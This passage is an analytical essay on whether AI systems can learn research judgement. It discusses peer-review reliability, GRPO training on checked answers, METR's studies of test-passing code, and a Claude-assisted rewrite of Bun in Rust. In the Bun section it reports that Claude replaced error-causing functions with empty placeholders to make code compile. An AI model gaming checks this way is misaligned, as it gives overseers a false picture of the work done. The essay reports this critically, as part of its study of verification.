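Public data could supply much of almost every item. For style, a machine could compare papers on arXiv, the mainstream physics archive, with those on viXra, an archive of unorthodox work.

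However, a machine could not simply copy the physicists' reasoning. A well-connected physicist would probably have heard of anyone important, so if she has never heard of an author, that suggests the author is not important. A language model may have been pretrained on the author's complete works, so its familiarity with a name means much less. It would have to estimate how often respected members of the field mention that name.

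The list also seems to conflict with Collins and Thorne's claim that almost all of these criteria are tacit, because the physicists put seven of them into words when Collins asked. They probably could not have said how much weight each deserved, or how a strong record would have made up for an obscure journal, so the judgement as a whole may still have been tacit. People can also misreport their reasons. A physicist who disliked the paper's style at first glance might have looked for a more respectable objection afterwards.

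Collins and Thorne's evidence on this point describes how a small group of physicists behaved. The claim that language models could not do the same is an inference from how models learn, since Collins and Thorne never showed the fringe paper to one. Researchers could test the claim directly, and fairly simply, by mixing the paper with a dozen recent mainstream ones, removing any hint about which was which, and asking both models and physicists what deserved a closer look.

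### What Collins and Thorne asked the models

The inference rests on their view that experts judge new ideas in conversation before much about them is published. Most ideas fail at this stage, and the literature contains little about how experts rejected them. As the surviving ideas appear in preprints and journals, researchers who disagreed at first notice "which way the wind is blowing" and join the consensus.

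Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other personally as spoken discourse, so some of that discourse already exists as text. The obstacle in those cases is that the messages are private, not that language models can't learn from them.

Collins and Thorne asked panels of models two questions from outside physics. One was whether vaccines cause autism. All the models said no, as one would expect, because scientists have settled the question at length in print. They wanted a baseline to see whether the answers changed as political pressure on the subject grew.

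The other question was a variation on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers a chance to switch. Switching raises the probability of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT later got this right. Collins and Thorne think this happened because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had put in the answer by hand, rather than because the model had become better at reasoning.

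To test this, Collins and Thorne invented a version that nobody had discussed. The few survivors of an apocalypse play the game, a contestant picks box A, and the host reveals a goat in box C. In late April 2025, all 20 models on the panel said the contestant should switch. None considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. Collins and Thorne then explained the original puzzle to a group of people and asked them about the new version. They received 14 replies and kept ten, all of which raised the possibility that the goat was now worth more. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which holds one with probability 2/3, or take the one in the open box if the rules allow it.

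The difference is striking, though the procedure exaggerates it somewhat. One of the four discarded replies was just "yes" and another just "no", so neither showed that the person had thought about the goat. People had also just heard the ordinary puzzle explained, so they may have looked for what had changed. Many of the 20 models were versions of the same few companies' products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent respondents.

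A more basic problem is that the models did not need private conversation to get this right, because novels and survival manuals contain plenty about the value of livestock after a disaster. Collins and Thorne acknowledge that their result could also be a case of overshadowing, in which a very common pattern in the training text leads a model to miss the details of a prompt. They describe a similar failure in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was given a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment where the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and still gave it a 50% chance of being alive. Such mistakes show that the models of early 2025 could overlook an obvious implication, which would matter for research. But they provide little evidence about whether physicists' talk contains something that models cannot learn from text.

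Collins and Thorne predict that models will soon solve the apocalypse puzzle because people will have written about it. Better reasoning would also let models solve it, so a correct answer from a newer model would not show which explanation was right. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by inventing new puzzles, keeping them unpublished and checking whether newer models solve more of them.

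### A model told to trust the fringe

In a separate study, released in April 2026, Collins and colleagues did give fringe physics papers to two custom versions of ChatGPT, both running GPT-5.1. One dealt with gravitational waves and the other with the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism and which physicists can measure but not derive from theory. Two physics professors chose ten viXra papers on each topic, which took about ten hours per topic. The team uploaded the papers and told the models to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They did not retrain the models.

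The physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, they gave the ordinary GPT-5.1 between 6 and 10 marks and the fringe version no more than 2. The fringe version's answers treated LIGO's signals as real but described them as waves in the vacuum or in the strength of the gravitational field, not as ripples in spacetime. The other version produced several supposedly exact formulas for the fine-structure constant. The authors who were not physicists admitted that they could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

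This is a useful warning to anyone who takes fluent prose as a sign of expertise. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise fringe science, because the instructions prohibited comparing the papers with mainstream work, which is how a physicist would recognise it. A physicist who agreed to answer only from those ten papers would also give fringe answers, though she would know they were fringe. The experiment would have tested the models' judgement better if the team had uploaded the papers without these instructions and asked whether they were worth following up.

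The ordinary version of GPT-5.1 did reasonably well. It described the proposed formulas for the fine-structure constant as speculative fits to the number with no support from physical theory, which was close to the physicists' view. The model had evidently learned the field's verdict on these ideas from published text. But Collins and Thorne expect models to do well on old questions like these, which have a large literature.

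### Immersion as a way of gathering examples

Some researchers describe the growth of their own judgement as something much like machine learning. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes research taste as largely intuition, trained through feedback on past decisions. The training is hard because the feedback is slow. A student may need months to find out whether a project was a good idea and will complete only a few projects during a doctorate. On this account, an experienced colleague is valuable partly because she can react to a proposal the same afternoon.

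This suggests a reply to premise 2: immersion may be only a slow way of gathering examples. A newcomer can learn from a community only through what she reads, sees, hears and tries. If she hears five verdicts a week on papers or proposals for 45 weeks a year, she will have heard 2,250 after ten years, about half the number of labelled examples that Gong and colleagues used to train their model for management research. Her examples are much richer, since she often hears the reasons and knows the people involved, and she also hears about the projects that nobody pursued. But these are differences in the quality of the data. If they explain why she learns, a machine with equally good data might learn too, without belonging to a community.

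The laser study supports this reply in one respect. The visitors needed to see a working laser and talk to someone who had built one, not to absorb a way of life. A film of the right workbench might have shown them how to mount the component to keep the lead short. But they also needed to ask questions. An American group that later followed an unusually complete set of published instructions, which included the manufacturers' part numbers, began by telephoning the people who had written them to check that the tolerances were correct.

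Asking questions gives a learner information that is missing from pairs of a situation *x* and an expert's judgement *y*. An apprentice facing *x* makes her own attempt *a* and receives a reaction *r*, which corrects a mistake she has actually made. A recording of someone else's apprenticeship would contain reactions to that person's mistakes, and a machine is likely to make different ones. A large enough archive might cover most of the machine's mistakes, but a learner that could put its own proposals to experts would probably need far fewer examples.

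Another difficulty, raised by Collins and Thorne, is that socialisation is structured. Physicists learn general physics before they enter a specialism, and they learn whom to trust from people they already have reason to trust. A machine that took in every conversation without this structure would absorb the views of cranks along with those of experts. This is a reasonable concern, but developers can choose what a model learns from, in what order and how much weight each source gets. If immersion works because it is structured, developers might be able to reproduce that structure.

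A harder problem is that a community's judgement keeps changing. When the battery supervisor says that conductivity work feels crowded, she is partly predicting what other groups will do next year, and her own choice and those of her colleagues will help make the prediction true or false. Examples from five years ago could teach a machine how people react to a crowded field but not which fields are crowded now. The machine would need a steady supply of new examples, much as a researcher who leaves a field for several years has to catch up before colleagues trust her judgement again.

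## How reliable expert judgement is

A newcomer who spends ten years absorbing a community's judgement gains something useful only if that judgement is good. People who argue that machines can't learn this judgement assume that it is. Psychologists have studied which professions develop reliable judgement. Scientists have also tested their own judgement, by having two groups review the same work and by checking how the work reviewers preferred turned out.

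### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, examines when people should trust a professional's intuition. The two had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, whose quick decisions impressed him. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

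They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues, though they don't have to be able to name them. Nurses in one neonatal unit could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests detected them, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

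Firefighting meets both conditions. A building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and the commander soon finds out whether she read the signs correctly. The commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single option, imagined how it would play out and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Chess meets the conditions too, since the board shows the whole position and every game has a result. Masters learn to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Stock picking fails the first condition, because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict a share's price. Practice therefore can't teach stock pickers reliable cues, even though prices give them constant feedback.

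Doctoral supervisors meet the conditions for only some of their decisions. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think most professionals have it. The battery supervisor learns within weeks whether an experiment was feasible, so her sense of what a student can finish in a year may well be skilled. She gets much less feedback on her judgement of which of three projects would contribute most, because she might supervise thirty students in her career, each project takes years, and the field changes in the meantime.

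Software architects are in a similar position. A load test shows within days whether a design is too slow, but a team may need years to discover that its system is hard to change, and by then the architect may have left. A senior engineer may distrust small services after watching two teams struggle with them, but those teams may have struggled for other reasons.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A supervisor who assigns her favourite project to her best student, and then spends the most time on it, may likewise be causing the success she predicted. She couldn't tell from her own confidence, because people feel as sure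 of unskilled intuitions as of skilled ones.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much scientists agree about each other's work. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

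The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1% and rejected 77% of each other's choices. The reviewers did better than chance, but the committees agreed on few of the papers they rated highest. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

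Some of this disagreement was mild. The disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if we ignore conflicts over papers that a committee had marked as borderline. But the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements. Excluding them raises the rate from 23.0% to about 27%. Some authors also wrote fuller replies to the more favourable set of reviews, which may have increased the disagreement.

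Hasty reviewing cannot be the whole explanation, because people who know the work as well as almost anyone also disagree about it. In a related survey, the organisers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and the co-authors disagreed about the papers' relative merits roughly a third of the time.

### How much individual reviewers agree

Raw agreement rates can mislead. Two reviewers who each reject 90% of papers at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

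κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each reviewer accepts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the 2021 committees, *p*ₒ was 0.770 and *p*ₑ was 0.649, so kappa was about 0.34.

Individual reviewers agree less than committees do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.21. This mean is based on 26 of the 70 coefficients that the studies supplied, although people often quote it as a result from all 48 studies. If two reviewers each accept half of all papers, a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree on 58.5% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

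The other 44 coefficients mostly measure how much of the variation in reviewers' scores is shared by reviewers of the same paper. The average was 0.34 or 0.23, depending on the statistical model. Both figures may be too high. Agreement was lower in the larger studies, which suggests that small studies were more likely to be published if they reported high agreement. Reviewers in the natural sciences agreed no more than those in the social sciences.

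Some researchers think kappa understates agreement. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, used an alternative version of the statistic and found that reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept. Low agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers lack skill. An editor might send a paper to a chemist and a statistician because they know different things, and both could be right about the part they understand.

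### Whether the preferred work turns out better

Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

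When the conference asked reviewers directly whether an accepted paper might have a major impact, their answers predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. These correlations probably understate how well reviewers can judge papers, since accepted papers have a narrow range of scores and citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value.

Grant review is closer to the supervisor's task, because reviewers judge a plan before anyone has carried it out. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile, with lower scores for better ones. An analysis of more than 130,000 funded grants found that those with better scores had more publications and citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) then looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, the range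 in which the agency now makes most of its choices. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If we draw one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant will have the better score about 54% of the time. Both findings can be true, because reviewers may be able to rank applications across the whole range but barely distinguish those near the top.

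Studies of funded grants may be unfair to the reviewers. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that these grants are a poor test of the scores because their scores fall in a narrow range, and the few funded despite worse scores are not typical of applications with those scores. NIH institutes also negotiate with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so the project that goes ahead may be better than the one the reviewers scored. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* found almost no correlation between review scores and later publications among 117 research groups, but it too covered only funded groups, which weakens the finding.

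None of these studies shows whether reviewers predict better when they know a topic more closely, as one would expect if specialists gain their judgement through immersion. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025), a registered trial, should help to answer this by randomly assigning proposals to reviewers whose expertise matches the content more or less closely.

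Current evidence suggests that experienced scientists have some skill at screening out weak work and much less at ranking what remains. The supervisor faces the harder task of ranking, since any of her three projects would yield a thesis. She may choose better than these studies suggest because she knows her laboratory and her student far better than a reviewer knows an applicant, but the studies give no direct evidence that she does.

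### What averaging can and cannot fix

Gong and colleagues accept that individual reviewers are unreliable, and their own panel of 48 management editors and editorial board members also agreed very little. But they argue that a field combines thousands of such judgements over decades, and that the combined record separates stronger from weaker work much more consistently than any one reviewer does.

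The Spearman-Brown formula shows how this can happen. Scale the scores so that their total variance is 1. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, then *r* of the variance is common to all reviewers and 1 − *r* is noise peculiar to one of them. Averaging *k* reviewers keeps the common part and divides the noise by *k*, as long as the noise is independent. The reliability of the average is therefore

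*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A reliability of 0.3 lies between the two averages that Bornmann and colleagues found. At that reliability, *R* is 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56, with three reviewers and 3/3.7, or about 0.81, with ten. NeurIPS papers usually have at least three reviewers. The average scores from the two committees correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and at 0.58 to 0.59 in 2021, close to what the formula predicts.

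The noise isn't always independent. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, about half the variance in scores was common to a paper's reviewers. They present this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees, but a reliability of 0.5 for single reviewers implies about 0.75 for averages of three. Discussion may explain the gap, because committee members who talk about a paper can move closer to each other without moving closer to the other committee. Their agreement would then overstate how reliable their scores are.

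Averaging also preserves any bias that all the reviewers share. Suppose that, of the 0.30 they have in common, 0.20 reflects the quality of the work and 0.10 reflects a liking for fashionable topics, unrelated to quality. The table shows where the variation in the average score would come from, with percentages rounded.

| Reviewers averaged | Reliability | Quality | Fashion | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
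| 1 | 0.30 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 38% | 19% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

More reviewers make the average a better guide to quality, but fashion still counts half as much as quality however many people take part. High reliability cannot reveal this bias, because a second group with the same liking for fashionable work would give the same scores. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, and so would agree perfectly while choosing badly. Cortes and Lawrence even see some benefit in inconsistency, since it occasionally lets through a type of paper that reviewers misjudge.

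Averaging reviewers' scores can particularly disadvantage unusual ideas. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that funding agencies typically rely on a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. A proposal scored 10, 9 and 2 loses to one scored 8, 7 and 7, even though two of the first proposal's three reviewers thought it outstanding.

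A machine can also remove noise by averaging over many cases instead of many reviewers. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, then tested both the clinicians and the models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. A machine trained on an inconsistent expert's judgements can therefore outperform that expert. But Goldberg's models used only 11 test scores, and the patients had an independent diagnosis to check against. A thesis proposal has no fixed list of features, and the right weights may change as the field changes.

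### What counts as a right answer

Anyone who trains a machine to choose research projects has to decide what it should predict. Given the supervisor's three options, it could predict which one she would pick, which one most electrolyte researchers would rate highest, or which one would eventually contribute most. A machine could do well on one of these targets and badly on another.

A machine meant to learn one expert's preferences can use her past choices as training examples. It would help a student who wanted to know what she would probably say as a supervisor. But it would also learn her blind spots, and thirty projects are not many to learn from.

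Review scores and publication decisions provide far more examples of the community's verdict. Each of them is noisy, which affects how we should judge the machine. A model that disagreed with 23% of a NeurIPS committee's decisions would do at least as well as a second committee of experts did. Collins and Thorne's example of the fringe physics paper also concerns the community's verdict, because they asked whether a machine would ignore what physicists ignore.

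Laboratories and funders care most about which research turns out well, but that is also the hardest target to observe. Citations are only a partial substitute, since they also depend on what the community already likes. A model that perfectly reproduced the NeurIPS reviewers' scores would still have been almost useless for predicting which accepted papers would be cited most. A model that could pick out those papers would lose marks for disagreeing with the reviewers if their scores were used as the right answers.

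## Why open-ended choices give no checkable reward

A maths problem has an answer that everyone accepts, and a program can check for it in a fraction of a second. Premise 3 is that open-ended judgement calls get no such quick and reliable verdict, so a machine has no score to train on. How serious this is depends on how training uses a score.

### How a model learns from a checked answer

Suppose a developer gives a model this problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? The developer keeps the answer, 400, in a separate file. The model attempts the problem eight times. Its attempts differ because the software picks each word fragment partly at random, using probabilities the model assigns. In six attempts, the model subtracts the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5 from 1,000 and stops at 300. In the other two, it also adds back the 100 multiples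 of 10, which it had subtracted twice, and reaches 400.

A short program compares the final number in each attempt with 400. It assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then has to turn these rewards into changes to the model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a widely used way of doing this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each attempt an advantage:

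*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In this example μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make every fragment of the right attempts more likely and every fragment of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. After many such problems, the model adds back the double-counted numbers more often, although nobody has shown it how.

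Shao and colleagues developed GRPO from an older method that trains a second model to estimate how well attempts usually do. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts, which takes much less computing. It raised their model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

The program checks only the final number, so an attempt that reached 400 through two mistakes that cancelled out would get the same reward as a sound solution. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a rare correct attempt also gets disproportionate weight. A single success among eight attempts has an advantage of 2.65, so one lucky guess can affect the model quite strongly.

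### When every attempt gets the same reward

GRPO learns by comparing attempts, so it needs some of them to do better than others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If *k* of *G* attempts are right, σ is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is largest when half the attempts are right and zero when all or none are. The table gives the values of σ for groups of eight, and how often each result occurs if the model solves the problem 5% of the time.

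| Right attempts out of eight | σ | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Frequency at a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 66.3% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 27.9% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | almost never |

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the model learns nothing from those groups. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups of eight would teach the model nothing because the attempts would be all right or all wrong. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models performed worse when a larger share of problems had no correct attempts (a correlation of −0.86). But weaker models would also fail more problems, so the correlation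 doesn't show how much these groups impair training.

Developers can sample more attempts. At the same 5% success rate, a group of 64 contains a success 96% of the time. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes a procedure that draws up to four extra groups when the first is unanimous, then drops the problem for that step if those are also unanimous. Five groups of eight contain a success about 87% of the time. This is practical because each attempt takes little computing. But more attempts don't help if the model's chance of success is exactly zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the dead zone, and gets around it by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution to finish, which requires somebody to have that solution already.

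Suppose the battery supervisor asks a model for eight thesis proposals. To train the model to write better ones, the rewards have to differ in a way that reflects quality, but nobody can tell this week which proposals are good. If a program gives them all the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If it assigns rewards by coin toss, the eight results will be mixed more than 99% of the time, so the model will change by a normal amount at each step, but in directions unrelated to the quality of the proposals.

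### What makes a task easy to check

Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts by observing that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a solution. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it was good for people would take years.

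Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for a task to be verifiable. Everyone must agree on what a good solution is, a check must take seconds, many checks must be able to run at once, the result must track quality closely, and the score should rank solutions instead of just marking them pass or fail, so that wrong attempts can still get different scores.

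Wei's main evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that most proposed benchmarks have been solved. This supports the claim that AI systems will master tasks that are easy to check. It is weaker support for the claim that they won't master the others, because, as Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. A model might also learn something from checkable problems that helps it with uncheckable ones.

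Wei adds that people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or good software tests. Whether they can do this for an open-ended judgement call depends on why it lacks a check. The outcome may come too late, or it may be noisy, and nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. People may also disagree about what counts as success, or the standard may change.

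### Waiting for the outcome

A doctoral project takes about four years, and any influence on the field comes later. In the experiments in *Where Groups Split*, each training step used eight attempts at each of 64 problems, or 512 attempts. If every attempt were a four-year thesis, 100 consecutive steps would take 400 years and 51,200 students.

Even when a choice takes years to prove good or bad, developers can test a model on past choices whose results are now known. A developer could give a model a description of what battery researchers knew in 2012, ask which of several projects then under way would succeed, and check the answer against what has happened since. A software project's history could be used in the same way, because it records which parts of the program engineers later had to rewrite.

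The model must not already know the outcome, though. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, call this a real challenge for work that uses citations and similar measures, which take years to accumulate. By then, a model may have read about the outcome in pretraining. The archive also contains results only for projects that somebody carried out. A model can learn from it to choose among those projects, but the archive has no result for scoring a new project that the model proposes.

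Early signs of progress can replace some of the waiting for a final outcome. Supervisors and software teams soon find out whether a plan is workable, which is useful for training a model, but these early signs don't show whether the plan was the best one available.

### Noisy outcomes and untried alternatives

Even good research directions usually fail. Suppose that 15% of the projects in one direction produce something that other groups adopt, compared with 10% in another. Any funder would want to know about a difference that large. To detect it, the funder would need to complete the following number of projects in each direction:

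*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a difference when there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80%. A supervisor with 30 students could put only 15 on each direction. The better direction would then produce more successes about 55% of the time, the worse one would produce more 24% of the time, and they would tie 21% of the time.

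The calculation treats the projects as independent and success as a simple yes or no. It also sets a higher standard than training needs, because training doesn't require proof that one particular direction is better than another. A model could learn a weak general tendency, such as crowded topics paying off less often, from thousands of projects that each provide very little evidence. Large differences also take far fewer projects to detect, with about 59 of each kind being enough to tell a 30% success rate from a 10% one. Enough data can therefore overcome the noise, though training may be expensive.

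More data of the same kind would not show how the untried projects would have turned out. All eight attempts at the maths problem got a reward, but the supervisor sees only the result of the project she picked. In GRPO, that project would be a group of one, whose average equals its only reward, so the advantage is always zero. Other methods can learn from a single result by comparing it with a prediction, but the prediction has to come from other projects, with different students and funding. If supervisors' favourite projects go to their best students, the model will overrate those projects.

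People could fix this by trying several options, or by choosing at random among options that seem equally good. A university department might draw lots between thesis projects that its supervisors rated equally. Over many draws, the best students would no longer end up mainly on the favoured projects, and the comparison would be fair. Detecting a modest difference would still take hundreds of projects.

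Records of software development have the same gap. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes SWE-RL, a system trained with GRPO to fix software faults. Its reward came from comparing the model's code with the fix that people had adopted. The trained model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. But this comparison can't reward a fix for being better than the one people chose, because the record contains only that one.

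### Disagreement about what counts as success

The battery supervisor's colleagues might agree on every fact about her three projects and still disagree about which is best. A company that wants to sell batteries in five years may value the manufacturing project most, while a physicist may value the one that explains why the electrolyte degrades. Waiting longer for the results would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which results are most worth having.

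Automated tests seem to give software a clearer standard, but engineers also want code to be readable, fit the rest of the project and be easy to change. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared code that passes tests with code that people would accept.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original human developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and considered none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix an attempt that passed. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the tasks.

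That sample was small, and METR's own staff reviewed it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know which changes came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, and METR used this figure to adjust for how strict or inconsistent they were. Even after the adjustment, the models' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score, and roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

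METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. The result matters for premise 3 because a model trained only on test results gets no reward for qualities the tests don't measure.

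Maintainers' approval would probably also be an imperfect reward, since they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Some of these disagreements were small, as the maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They also lacked the automatic checks that normally help them.

Both studies concern code for tasks that somebody had already specified, not large design choices. The human-written changes in the 2026 sample averaged only about 17 lines. METR did not follow the code after the review, so when a maintainer rejected something as hard to maintain, that was an untested prediction. Testing such a prediction for the ordering system would mean following both designs through years of changes.

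Human judgement also affects what the tests measure. In a blog post about verification, Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. One engineer might test how the system behaves when the network fails, while another might never think to do so.

A developer can deal with disagreement by choosing whose standard to use and writing it down. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a coding benchmark in which more than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects turned their own reviewing standards into grading criteria. Some criteria are reasons to reject a change outright, and others concern matters such as style. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, says each task took more than 40 hours to prepare. Rubrics like these are a common response to what Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call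 the "verification gap" in open-ended tasks. They make one group's standard usable without resolving the disagreement over whether it is the right one.

### Rewriting Bun

A recent software project shows that checking work can be much easier than checking the decision to do it. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and its main code was in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate more than 500,000 lines of that code into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

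Bun already had a large set of tests that worked whichever language Bun was written in. On one operating system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. He accepted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's published prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

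The tests checked each attempt automatically, much as a verifiable reward does, although Sumner was not training a model. They also had similar weaknesses. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, and he had to change the instructions. The finished version had 19 known new faults that the tests had not caught, and the team has since fixed them all.

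The decision to switch languages had no such test. Bun had frequent memory errors, and Sumner could have kept fixing them one by one, imposed stricter rules on the Zig code, or moved to C++ or Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler catches many of these errors. Bun's tests could show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version, but not that switching was a good idea.

Sumner soon reported that the Rust version of Bun fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster. In one trial that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version inside its Claude Code product. But these figures compare Bun before and after the change, so they don't show what would have happened if the team had spent the same money and attention on improving the Zig code. It will also be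 years before anyone knows whether the Rust code is easier to maintain.

People can also disagree about what counts as success for Bun. Sumner points to more than 22 million downloads a month. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, recalls that early in his time with Zig, Sumner took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Kelley created Zig, so he has a stake in this too. A model rewarded for downloads could learn quite different habits from one rewarded for Kelley's approval.

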